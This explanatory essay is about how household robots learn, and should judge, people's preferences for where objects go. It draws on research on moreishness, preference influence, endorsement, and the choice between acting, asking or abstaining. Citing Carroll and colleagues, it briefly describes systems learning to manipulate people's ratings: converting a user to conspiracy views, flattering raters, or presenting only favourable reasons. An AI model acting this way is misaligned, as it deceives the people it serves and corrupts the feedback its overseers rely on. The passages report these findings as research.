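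In their model, a user has two selves. "System 1" is impulsive and responds only to the current item, while "system 2" thinks ahead. After each post or video, system 1 carries on to the next with probability p, whatever system 2 wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the *moreishness* of the content. System 2 gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants another with probability q. Each item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. The average session length T and the average net benefit S to system 2 are

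T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the items system 2 wants, and the second covers those the user consumes after system 2 wants to stop. If S would be negative, the user stays away. With v = 3 and W = 1, the formulas give these results.

| Content | q | p | Session length T | Benefit S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
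| Interesting for longer | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Harder to stop | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 | 2 |
| Harder still to stop | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

Sessions are equally long whether the content stays interesting for longer or is harder to stop using, but the user benefits four times as much in the first case. Session length alone doesn't distinguish the two. If a platform that recorded only session length kept making its content harder to stop using, sessions would lengthen until the user got nothing out of them, and after that the user would abruptly quit.

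To adapt the idea to the mug, suppose Ana acts on impulse with probability p and leaves the mug on the desk. Otherwise she thinks about it, and then leaves it there with probability d. The mug is on the desk on a fraction p + (1 − p)d of evenings. That fraction is 90% if p = 0.9 and d = 0, which means she never chooses the desk when she thinks about it. It is also 90% if p = 0.5 and d = 0.8. And it is 90% if p = 0 and d = 0.9, which means she always thinks about it and chooses the desk nine times out of ten.

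Kleinberg and colleagues would still use behaviour, because platforms have far more data on what users do than on how satisfied they are. They propose using a small number of survey answers to find out where behaviour is a good guide. A platform could, for example, ask users how long they had meant to stay and use any extra time they spent to estimate moreishness.

A robot's designer could do something similar by asking Ana about 20 of her 200 belongings. If she wants nearly all the kitchen utensils kept where she leaves them, but only half of the things she carries from room to room, the robot can keep learning about utensils from her behaviour. Because questions have drawbacks too, it can ask only about her other belongings.

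### A robot that learns from its own tidying

Once the robot starts work, the mug's position no longer depends on Ana alone. Suppose the robot watched for ten evenings, found the mug on the desk on nine of them, and then put it there itself every evening for the next 90. If it counts all 100 evenings, the desk's share rises from 90% to 99%, although the robot has learned nothing about Ana since the tenth. It could avoid this error by recording who moved the mug and leaving out its own placements.

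That would not be enough, because Ana will adjust to the robot. If it always returns the mug to the desk, she may give up taking it to the kitchen. If it always takes the mug to the kitchen, she may also stop taking it there herself, because the robot will do it for her. In both cases, 100% of her own placements would be on the desk, though she would be giving in to the robot in the first and relying on it in the second.

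Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this kind of problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* by letting the reward function change. In their model, a person's ratings depend on a state of mind, θ, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions, and the machine's actions can alter θ. They say a machine influences someone if θ develops differently than it would have if the machine had done nothing.

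In their main example, Bob does not want to see conspiracy theories, and he rates the first exposure at −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates each further exposure at +100. A system that maximises the ratings Bob gives at each step will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

For a household version, suppose the robot has three options each evening: take Ana's mug to the kitchen, wash it and return it to the desk, or leave it alone. At first, Ana rates the kitchen at +1 and the desk at −1. After one evening of having the mug washed and returned, she gets used to it, and from then on she rates the desk at +2 and the kitchen at −2. She always rates leaving it alone at 0. For ten evenings of this, the table applies each of the eight objectives that Carroll and colleagues compare.

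| Ratings that count | Best plan for the mug | Weakness of the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's each evening, as they are then | Desk, with 17 points against 10 for the kitchen | Can reward the robot for changing her |
| Ana's on the last evening | Desk, 20 against 10 | Ignores what she wanted before |
| Ana's on the first evening | Kitchen, 10 against −10 | Can hold her to wishes she would have outgrown |
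| Those she would have had without the robot | Kitchen | Gives up on helping her wishes improve |
| Ana's each evening, excluding plans that change her | Kitchen | Often leaves the machine little to do |
| Ana's tonight, ignoring later evenings | Kitchen | Can still influence her, and misses long-term costs |
| Those of the Ana whom the designer thinks is right | Depends on the designer | Someone has to choose |
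| Both Anas', with neither worse off than if the robot did nothing | Nothing | Often too cautious |

The last objective recommends nothing because any plan that one version of Ana likes better than inaction, the other likes less.

Using the ratings from the first evening seems the safest choice here, but only because the robot arrived before Ana changed. If she had already been used to the desk service, the robot would have continued it even if she later stopped liking it. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet. An assistant that served this ambition would encourage him until he became a poet, and he would then hate being one.

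Most existing training has a related weakness, because the preference data usually stays the same after developers collect it, while users keep changing. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points this out for language models. A preference vector from Ana's first week with the robot would have the same problem. Carroll and colleagues doubt that any single objective is right in every setting, but they are somewhat reassured that people generally manage to help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to do it.

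### Wanting to want the mug in the kitchen

To choose between the two versions of Ana, a designer needs some idea of which wishes have authority. In 1971, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as leave the mug and get on with the day, from second-order desires, which are desires to have some other desire. Ana may wish that her liking for a clear desk were strong enough to make her carry the mug to the kitchen. Frankfurt would call this a second-order volition, because she wants a particular desire to move her to act.

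On this account, the mug is on the desk because of a desire Ana would rather not act on, so the robot should take it to the kitchen. The account also makes sense of Kirsh's dieters, who keep certain foods in the pantry to make it harder to act on a desire they disown.

The idea of second-order desires is less helpful with most other belongings, because people probably have no such desires about them. Ben may leave his mug by the sofa without wishing he wanted anything else. It is also not obvious why the higher desire should take priority. Ana may wish she cared more about a clear desk only because her mother always did. She could ask herself whether she approves of that wish, but then she could ask the same about her approval. In later work, Frankfurt paid more attention to whether a person identifies wholeheartedly with a desire. A researcher could at least ask Ana whether her wish for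 a clear desk feels like her own or like someone else's rule.

### Advice from a better-informed Ana

The philosopher Peter Railton appealed to information instead. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains how such views developed. If whatever Ana desires were good for her, a strong drug would be good for her even if she wanted it only because she didn't know its long-term effects. A better theory might count only what she would desire if fully informed.

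But a fully informed Ana would be a different person with different needs. Shemmer imagines an uneducated labourer whose informed self has learned the joy of proving theorems and wants to work on a hard problem. That wish has little to do with what would be good for the labourer. Railton therefore asks what the informed self would want the actual person to want. *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes his description of A+, a version of a person A who has "complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his environment" and considers what A should seek in A's own circumstances.

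The difference matters for useful clutter. A fully informed Ana would know every deadline, so she wouldn't need a letter against the fruit bowl as a reminder, but she would still advise the real Ana, who forgets things, to leave it there. She would also know whether the mug marks the wood and whether Ana really works better at a clear desk. She might recommend keeping the mug in the kitchen, or tell Ana to buy a coaster and stop worrying.

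*On the limits of idealized values* describes two kinds of mistake that better information could correct. Alfred wants his puppy to be happy but doesn't know that it is a simple robot with no consciousness. Betty feels passionate about a cause but doesn't know where her feelings come from. Ana could be wrong about a fact, such as whether steam damages tablets, or about her own reasons for wanting a clear desk. A household robot is more likely to help her correct the factual mistake.

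David Sobel and Connie Rosati argued in the mid-1990s that the idea of a fully informed adviser is incoherent. To compare two lives, the adviser would have to know what each is like for the person living it, but some points of view exclude one another. Norlin (1995), in a review of Rosati's paper, gives the example of a choice between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness. Someone who could fully appreciate both might have no character of her own on which to base a preference.

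This is a serious problem for choices that change who a person is. It hardly affects where Ana keeps her mug, because she can consider the desk and the kitchen from the same point of view. It might affect a decision to give away most of her belongings and live in a nearly empty flat.

Rosati also objected that a person may not care what her informed self wants, and this objection does apply to the mug. Norlin's analogy is expecting someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary chocolate-obsessed self wants her to. A possible solution, which Norlin thinks Rosati might accept, is to require only as much information as the person can have. This is also more practical, since a researcher can tell Ana a few relevant facts but can't make her omniscient.

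Shemmer also argues that the adviser has to care about Ana, but that a theory of what is good for her can't simply require benevolence, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone. Shemmer proposes instead that the adviser must be able, at least in principle, to justify the advice to the actual person or to somebody she has good reason to trust. A robot that moved the medicine box to the latched cupboard could meet this condition by telling Ana that the child can now reach the bathroom cabinet. Telling her only that, according to its model, an ideal Ana would want the mug in the kitchen would not be enough.

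### Is there a hidden Ana to find?

If we use the two-self model or the informed adviser, we assume that Ana has a settled preference underneath her lapses. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise economists for making this assumption. In their view, much of behavioural economics models a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell, and attributes any inconsistent choice to the shell.

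In one of their examples, an experiment from 1990, students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who first received a mug and then considered selling it back valued it at $7.12. Both groups could leave with the same things, so the difference seems irrational, but the experiment doesn't show which figure is the mistake.

Something similar could happen when a researcher asks Ana about her own mug. She might say that the robot needn't move it to the kitchen if she is shown a picture of it on the desk, and that the robot needn't move it to the desk if the picture shows it in the kitchen. If so, she may have no true preference that either answer distorts.

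Thinking harder might not give a person a single ranking of the options. Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but no limits on information, attention, intelligence or self-control. SuperReasoner knows exactly how healthy the fruit is and how enjoyable the cake would be, but these facts may not determine which he prefers. If they don't, he makes no error by taking whichever is at the front, as Joe does.

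Infante and colleagues also do not accept system 2 as the true self. The automatic processes of system 1 evolved earlier, and system 2 may mostly help when they run into difficulty, so there is little reason to expect system 2 to have a complete set of preferences of its own. This undermines Kleinberg and colleagues' decision to treat system 2's preferences as the user's actual ones. Their result that behaviour alone is ambiguous still holds, because it requires only that different motives can produce the same behaviour.

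*The econ within or the econ above* defends the practice of correcting inconsistent preferences. It argues that economists can explain the practice without imagining a rational agent inside anyone. They can appeal instead to structural rationality, which roughly means that a person's attitudes fit together. This may well answer the objection about psychology. But if Ana gives two answers that don't fit together, she can restore consistency by dropping either one.

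Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial, such as paying more than necessary for the same energy, because price ranks the tariffs regardless of how the customer sees them. The medicine box is closer to this case, since a place within the child's reach is more dangerous however a researcher words the question. The mug is closer to the choice between cake and fruit, which has no such independent standard.

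For the harder cases, they suggest either respecting people's choices as they are or building a simplified model of their preferences without claiming to have discovered the real ones. A robot could take the second approach by treating "mug in the kitchen" as a working rule and dropping it if Ana objects.

### What a good helper would do

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its role, which the people it affects should negotiate and agree on. They treat preferences as evidence about how to meet those standards. In their view, much existing preference data is already evidence of this kind. When people compare a chatbot's answers for helpfulness, they judge how good each answer is as an answer, and may have no personal stake in it. The strangers who judged placement predictions in PARSEC were in much the same position.

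By their account, a good assistant does not assume it knows for certain what a person wants, and is wary of assuming that preferences in one setting apply in another. If a choice is hard, the assistant helps the person decide without pretending to know the best option. It respects the values behind a request, allows them to change, and considers other people's values.

This gives a plausible answer for the mug. A good household helper would probably check with Ana once, take the used mug to the kitchen at the end of the day, and leave her notes where they were. It would have no reason to put a dirty mug back on the desk just because it predicted that Ana would leave it there. It also wouldn't have to decide whether a hidden, rational Ana prefers the kitchen.

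The verdict relies on what people generally expect of helpers, though, so it is partly a default placement. If Ana wanted the mug on her desk, the assistant could not learn that from the standard alone. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant still has to learn each user's preferences. Ana and Ben might also find it as hard to agree on the standards as on the teapot. The approach is more useful where a misplaced item could hurt someone, because a good helper would not leave tablets within a child's reach, whatever the parents usually do.

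Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard informed preferences as only a partial solution, because some changes in what people value don't come from learning anything. Ana may come to like a bare desk, for example, without her new taste being any better informed than the old one. A robot that waited for her final, informed view might never get one.

### Asking, trying it out and asking again

Together, these accounts suggest how to collect better evidence than a log of placements, though none defines endorsement in a way a robot could compute. A researcher could begin by having the robot leave the mug alone for four weeks and record where Ana puts it. This shows what she does without help, which is the baseline Carroll and colleagues use to define influence.

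The researcher would then wait until Ana is neither in a hurry nor about to put the mug down, and ask where she would like it to be in the evening. The time of day can affect even an answer about the future. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack than those who chose after lunch, even when it would arrive at the same time of day. It would therefore be sensible to ask Ana twice, perhaps on a Saturday morning and on a Tuesday after work.

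Each time, Ana should see several alternatives, such as the desk, the kitchen and a tray beside the desk, with reasons for and against each. The researcher should vary where the mug is in the pictures and tell her that it is fine not to mind where it goes. Somebody other than the robot should choose the reasons, because a robot scored on Ana's approval could learn to present only those that favour what it already did. Carroll and colleagues warn that when people rate a chatbot's answers after reading them, training may reward it for winning them over by flattery or by hiding information.

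Next, the robot would follow her answer for several weeks and then stop, and the researcher would ask her twice more. If she picked one of the three places at random each time, the chance of her giving the same answer all four times would be only 1 in 27. She might also repeat an answer because she remembers giving it, but a gap of several weeks makes that less likely.

Whether Ana goes back to leaving the mug on the desk is hard to interpret without her later answers.

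| What Ana says after the trial | What she does once the robot stops | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Takes the mug there herself | She endorses the kitchen and can now act on it |
| Kitchen | Leaves it on the desk and misses the help | She endorses the kitchen, but habit or lack of time gets in the way |
| Kitchen | Leaves it on the desk and isn't bothered | She may be saying what she thinks she ought to say |
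| Desk | Leaves it on the desk | She has learned that she likes it to hand, or her first answer was never firm |
| Different places, depending on the picture | Either | She has no settled preference, so both places are acceptable |

The evidence is strongest if Ana chose the kitchen before the trial and still chooses it afterwards. If she changed her mind during the trial, she may have learned something or merely got used to what the robot did. The researcher could show her her earlier and later answers and ask whether she is happy with the way they changed.

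Some placement studies have included parts of this test. Kapelyukh and Johns showed people arrangements that a model had made for them, as did Abdo and colleagues. Fashae and colleagues asked people for their reasons. None of these studies gave people arguments for the alternatives and then followed them for weeks to see where things ended up, so their results can't show how often a correct prediction of behaviour would fail to match what people endorse at home.

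Even the full test could miss resignation. If Ana lets the shoes pile up because she would have to sort them, she may give the same answer on Saturday, on Tuesday and two months later, because she expects to do the sorting each time. The researcher should also ask where she would want the shoes if Ben kept the rack in order. It would be better still to have Ben do this for a month, because Ana may not believe in that arrangement until she has lived with it.

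## Deciding whether to move an object, ask or leave it

A robot that finds Ana's mug on the floor can put it away, ask her where it goes, or leave it alone. The best choice depends on how well the robot can guess where the mug belongs, how much trouble a mistake would cause, and how much a question would bother her.

### Comparing the costs

Suppose Ana would spend 10 minutes searching for a misplaced mug, or 1 minute answering a question about where it goes. If the robot leaves the mug on the floor, somebody will have to spend 1.5 minutes picking it up later. If the robot's best guess is right with probability p, the expected loss from moving the mug is (1 − p) × 10 minutes. The robot should choose the option with the lowest expected loss. The table also includes a decision to throw away a child's drawing, where a mistake is as bad as losing 500 minutes.

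| Possible action | Confidence | Cost of acting | Cost of asking | Cost of leaving | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put the mug away | 80% | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | Ask |
| Put the mug away | 95% | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | Act |
| Throw the drawing away | 99% | 5 | 1 | 1.5 | Ask |

Acting has a lower expected penalty than asking when p is greater than 1 − (penalty for a question ÷ penalty for a mistake). The threshold is 90% for the mug and 99.8% for the drawing.

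How disruptive a question is changes during the day. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a robot that treats an interruption as highly disruptive just after it has asked something, then as steadily less disruptive until it reaches a minimum. Suppose Ana would lose 3 minutes to a second question asked immediately after the first, and that this loss falls steadily to 1 minute over the next hour. At 80% confidence, the robot should leave the mug for the first 45 minutes, then ask.

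The table also assumes that Ana's answer is always useful. Pathak and Krishna (2026) drop this assumption in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, which studies a robot that has failed at a task and must decide whether to act on its own diagnosis or ask a person. Their scripted stand-in for the person gives the right answer 80% of the time, an unhelpful one 15% of the time and a wrong one 5% of the time. If Ana were equally unreliable, and the robot left the mug alone after an unhelpful answer, the expected time lost by asking would be 1 + 0.15 × 1.5 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.725 minutes. At 80% confidence, the robot should then leave the mug where it is.

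A robot may also misunderstand a correct answer. When the stand-in described the cause of a failure in everyday words instead of repeating one of the listed options, accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.54 for one of the four models tested and from 0.77 to 0.48 for another. Ana might say that the mug goes "with the others", and the robot would have to work out which others she meant.

Some mistakes are much worse than others, and a single penalty for all of them would hide this. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) sets a separate penalty for each kind of mistake a robot can make when deciding whether to carry out an instruction, ask about it or refuse. The penalty is 20 for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 2 for asking about an unsafe one, 1 for asking about a clear and safe one, and 4 for refusing a clear and safe one. If an instruction is clear and safe with probability 0.9 and unsafe with probability 0.1,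 the expected penalty is 0.1 × 20 = 2 for carrying it out, 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 for asking, and 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 for refusing, so the robot should ask.

Derner fitted the method on 432 household instructions and tested it on 441 others, using three small language models with and without a reasoning step. The average penalty per instruction was 0.28, compared with 0.83 when a simple prompt had the models choose what to do and 0.57 when the prompt stated the penalties. The method did not carry out any of 142 unsafe instructions, some of them from outside the home. But the simple prompt carried out an unsafe instruction in only one of 852 decisions, so most of the reduction must have come from avoiding other mistakes. The method also carried out only 72% of clear household instructions, against 92% for the simple prompt, and asked about 29% of all household instructions, against 23%.

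### What the confidence figure has to mean

These calculations work only if the robot's confidence is calibrated, meaning it is right about 80% of the time when its confidence is 80%. If it is right only 80% of the time when its confidence is 95%, it will keep moving mugs when it should ask, and each move will waste 2 minutes on average.

Language models do not reliably give such a figure. Pathak and Krishna tested six open models that take in images and text. When asked why an object had slipped from the robot's grip, one gave a confidence of 50 out of 100 every time. Another always gave 100, even when it answered that nobody could determine the cause. None correctly adjusted how often it asked questions to match the penalty for asking. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on a model's measured accuracy instead of its stated confidence. Their models were small by late-2026 standards,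 and the newer ones Derner tested did respond to stated penalties, though not as well as the explicit calculation.

Asking a model the same question repeatedly may not help much either. Derner had each model classify every instruction ten times and used the share of matching answers as a measure of confidence. All ten answers matched for 74% to 98% of the instructions used for fitting, depending on the model and whether it reasoned first. To convert full agreement into a probability, the method has to allow some chance that all ten answers are wrong. In two of the six setups, the fitted chance was so high that a robot relying on agreement alone would never have carried out a clear instruction. Derner fixed this by adding the models' ratings of how ambiguous, infeasible and risky each instruction was.

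A robot could check its calibration at home by keeping a tally, but the evidence builds up slowly. A robot that is right 90% of the time has a 12% chance of getting 20 placements in a row right, so a perfect record over 20 mugs doesn't show that it is 95% accurate. To show that it makes fewer than one mistake in 500 when throwing things away, it would need about 1,500 correct decisions in a row. No family will give it that many chances, so the robot should ask before it throws away anything that might matter.

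When the robot decides whether to move Ana's coffee mug, ask or leave it, p has to be the probability that she would be content with the place. A robot could be perfectly calibrated about where she will leave the mug tonight and still be wrong about p. A log of where she puts things can't be used to calibrate p, so the robot has to rely on her answers and her reactions to its past moves, which are far fewer.

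### Leaving things unplaced

*Abstention* means leaving an object where it is because the system judges that it should not be moved. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), a benchmark for robots that answer questions about their surroundings, lists dependence on personal preference as one good reason not to answer. A tidying robot can't abstain every time preferences matter, because nearly everything it does depends on somebody's preferences, so it needs a way to decide which objects to leave.

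Collin and Ayub built this choice into their hybrid system, APOLLO. Its small model learns a list of 32 numbers for each object and each surface from one person's past arrangements of a room. It adjusts a surface's list to reflect what is already there and what is elsewhere in the room, then scores a placement by how well the object's list matches the surface's. The options are the shelves, the drawers and "unplaced", and the model turns their scores into a probability for each.

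If the two highest probabilities are close together, APOLLO consults a language model. Suppose the small model gives a drawer 0.48 and a cabinet 0.41. The gap of 0.07 is below the cutoff of 0.15 that Collin and Ayub used for PARSEC, so the language model would decide. The gap is a crude measure of doubt. If the drawer had a probability of 0.30 and seven other places had 0.10 each, the gap would be 0.20, and APOLLO would choose the drawer even though it was probably wrong. The cutoff is also the same for a medicine box as for a mug, although misplacing the medicine could do more harm.

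On PARSEC, the benchmark built from real people's arrangements, APOLLO had a placement accuracy of 0.61 and sent 23% of objects to the language model. ContextSortLM and the small model on its own both scored 0.59. Collin and Ayub chose the cutoff by trying different values on the two models' predictions, which may account for part of the gain. The small model's tie with ContextSortLM is probably the more useful result, because the small model runs on an ordinary processor and ContextSortLM used a language model for every object.

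PARSEC doesn't test abstention, so Collin and Ayub created APOR, a benchmark of 900 arrangements in which some objects should stay unplaced. The table shows the share of correct decisions.

| Method | Objects that have a place | Objects that should stay unplaced | All objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContextSortLM | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Small model alone | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| APOLLO | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.39 |

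The language model was better than the small model at choosing places but worse at leaving things alone. However, the small model's 0.56 may partly reflect a general tendency to leave objects unplaced. A robot that never moved anything would score 1.0 in the middle column, 0 in the first and roughly 0.30 overall, which is higher than ContextSortLM's overall score.

APOR's 30 users are also invented. A language model played characters such as an "Exclusionist", who keeps very little on display, and decided where each would put things. Collin and Ayub then randomly discarded 60% of the objects the model had left unplaced, so that these wouldn't dominate the benchmark. The results therefore show whether a method can pick up a language model's idea of a consistent character, but not how often real people want things left alone or whether anyone would be happy with the outcome. Collin and Ayub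 caution that APOR is not validated data on human preferences, and they plan studies with people.

APOR also uses "unplaced" narrowly, to mean that an object has no part in how the user wants the room organised. That might apply to a stray screwdriver in the bathroom, but not to the school project, which belongs in the flat and will eventually need a place, even though nobody should move it tonight.

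### Looking before asking

A robot can sometimes resolve its uncertainty about an object without asking anyone. The main example in *Toward Grounded Commonsense Reasoning* (Kwon, Hu and colleagues, 2023) is a desk with an elaborate Lego sports car on it. Most people asked to clean the desk would leave the car intact, but a robot may see only part of it behind a bag, and the label "toy car" would suggest putting it away.

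Their system starts with a list of the objects on a surface. A language model writes a question about each one, such as whether the car is made of Lego, and picks the camera angle most likely to show the answer. The robot takes a close-up from that angle, and a second model answers the question from the picture. After up to five rounds, the language model chooses what to do with each object.

To test this, Kwon and colleagues had 51 people photograph 70 messy surfaces, mostly office desks. The dataset covers 308 objects, each with a view of the whole scene and five close-ups. For every object, a language model proposed five possible conditions and a suitable action for each. For example, the robot should leave a cup alone if it is clean but wash it if it has dried residue inside. Five people then looked at the photographs and chose the best option.

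Asking questions and taking close-ups improved accuracy by an average of 27.7% over a version that had only the list of objects. Taking close-ups improved accuracy by only 6% over asking questions about the original photograph, and that difference was not statistically significant. In a further test, a robot arm handled 11 objects on two surfaces, including the Lego car and a half-built train set. When a person answered its questions about the pictures, the system did as well as a human who could see everything. However, Kwon and colleagues had chosen these objects so that the right action would be obvious.

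The right action was less obvious with ordinary surfaces, and the people who chose the answers agreed only 67% of the time. Some disagreements were about taste, such as how much dust makes a keyboard dirty. Kwon and colleagues took eight questions that both the system and a human had got wrong, and asked one participant what preference might explain each expected answer. They used one question to adjust the prompt. With the preferences added, the system answered six of the other seven correctly. This shows that a language model can apply a stated preference, but the system didn't have to discover any.

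A close-up of the school project could show wet glue, numbered pieces or a worksheet with Friday's date on it, any of which would be a strong reason to leave the table alone. If the robot finds none of these, it still can't tell whether the child has finished or will carry on after breakfast. Suppose redoing the work would take 240 minutes and asking would take 1. The robot should then pack the project away without asking only if the chance that it is unfinished is below 1 in 240, and a photograph is unlikely to justify that much confidence. Leaving the project there does almost no harm until the family needs the table for dinner, when the robot should ask the child.

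### Choosing the question

A question is worth more if the answer would change what the robot does. *APRICOT* (Wang, Chin and colleagues, 2024) applies this idea to stocking a fridge. After two demonstrations, a language model proposes five preferences that fit both, and the system treats them as equally likely. It drafts a plan for each preference, and if one plan would do well enough under all five, it doesn't ask a question.

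Otherwise, it looks for the yes-or-no question that is expected to remove the most uncertainty. It measures uncertainty as entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally likely possibilities and 0 for a single one. The value of a question is

entropy now − average entropy after the answer

Suppose Ana has put tea on the upper shelf and a bag of flour on the lower one. Four rules would explain this: the upper shelf is for drinks, for light things, for things she uses daily, or only for tea. The next item is a heavy tin of coffee that she uses every day.

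| Question | Rules that predict "yes" | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the coffee go on the upper shelf? | Two of four | 1 bit |
| Is the upper shelf only for tea? | One of four | 0.81 bits |
| Does the tea go on the upper shelf? | All four | 0 bits |

The first question is the best because it eliminates two of the four rules whatever Ana says. If the next item were another packet of the same tea, all four rules would put it on the upper shelf, so the robot could put it there without asking. A robot that was unsure whether the family cares more about keeping things within reach or grouping them should ask about the teapot, not the mug, because the mug belongs on the open shelf either way.

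In 100 test cases, APRICOT identified a preference equivalent to the true one 58% of the time, asking an average of 2.15 questions. A method that asked no questions succeeded 35% of the time. A language model that ran the whole conversation by itself asked more than three times as many questions as APRICOT but succeeded only 39% of the time.

A language model also played the user in these tests. It answered according to a definite preference, whereas a real person's answer may depend on the time of day or on how the robot phrases the question. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the system assumes one of its five candidate explanations is right. If Ben keeps the teapot by the stove because he is fond of it, and fondness isn't among the candidates, more questions will only help the robot choose among wrong explanations. An open question, such as "Is there another reason it's here?", might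 work better, though the answer would be harder to process.

### Choosing the moment

*EgoAsk* tests whether people would rather answer questions while they tidy or afterwards. Smart glasses share the wearer's view with a robot, and the system asks about an object only if the answer would be relevant to what the person is doing and useful for helping later. In a simulated home, 18 participants each tidied three sets of five objects and taught the robot in three ways: volunteering information while tidying, answering questions afterwards, and answering questions while tidying. They rated the burden of each method from 1 to 7.

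| Average burden | Volunteering information | Questions afterwards | Questions during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping track of what the robot still needs | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled an object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |

When the robot asked questions, people didn't have to work out what information it needed. One participant said that without a question they would hardly have mentioned where they usually keep a laptop or what they use it for. Answering on the spot also required less recall than answering later, although this result comes from a single questionnaire item. The evidence that answering on the spot was more disruptive is weaker, because the difference across the three methods was not statistically significant, and overall workload hardly changed.

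Eleven of the 18 participants most liked being asked questions during tidying, five preferred questions afterwards, and two preferred to volunteer information. The participants were aged 19 to 33, and each took part in only one session. People might become less patient with questions after a month. The study also didn't measure whether the robot learned the right things, so the method people liked best may not teach a robot most accurately.

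A robot probably doesn't have to time all its questions the same way. One participant suggested that it ask immediately about objects whose place varies, but not about those with a fixed place. With Ana, it might ask about the letter while she is propping it against the fruit bowl, when the reason is fresh in her mind. Questions about the spice jars could wait until the weekend.

### Making mistakes cheaper to undo

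A robot can also reduce the work its mistakes cause. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) measure an incorrect action by the extra effort a person spends undoing or redoing it. They used a simulated person, who adapts to what the robot does, to test robots that act without instructions. In these tests, some earlier methods that had looked good on fixed recordings of behaviour created more work than they saved.

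The simplest safeguard is a record of where everything was and where the robot put it. If Ana can ask where her mug went, she might lose 2 minutes to a mistake instead of 10. Moving the mug at 80% confidence would then lose her 0.4 minutes on average, and the threshold for acting without asking would fall from 90% to 50%, so the robot would make more mistakes. If it moved 20 objects in an evening at 60% confidence, it would misplace about eight, and the family would spend 16 minutes putting them right. Answering 20 questions would have taken 20 minutes, but many people would probably prefer that to a robot that is wrong so often.

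The record also creates a privacy risk. A log of the medicine box would show when Ana takes her tablets, and a log of the whole flat would show who was at home and when. One participant in the EgoAsk study wanted the data to stay on local devices. The robot could also delete entries after a few weeks, since most people would have noticed a missing item by then.

Reversible moves help most with things the robot would otherwise throw away. It could put doubtful papers in a box for a month, so that a drawing would take 5 minutes to recover instead of being a loss equivalent to 500 minutes. The box takes up space, somebody has to check it, and it wouldn't work for leftovers. If the family needs the table, the robot could photograph the school project in case a piece shifts, then slide the whole project onto a tray. This preserves the layout better than packing the pieces into a box, but it won't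 work if glue has stuck the project to the table.

Correcting the robot has to be easy, or people will stop doing it. They also need to know what the robot has learned from a correction. A participant in the EgoAsk study complained that the robot said it had remembered an answer without saying what it had remembered. EgoAsk recommends that the robot repeat back the object, the fact and any qualification such as "usually", and immediately offer to undo the change. This makes every exchange a little longer, but it could prevent a lasting error. For example, Ana might say "not there" because she is about to use the mug, and the robot would otherwise record a permanent rule against that shelf.

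If Ana doesn't correct a placement, she may approve of it, or she may have given up correcting the robot. Counting her silence as approval would make the robot more confident in the placement in either case. It would be safer to give silence little weight and occasionally ask about a placement she has never commented on.

Some harm happens before anyone can undo the move. Putting the letter back against the fruit bowl doesn't help if Ana has already missed the deadline, and a record of where the tablets were is no help once the child has swallowed them. For objects like these, the robot's estimate of the harm from a mistake has to include what could happen before somebody notices it.
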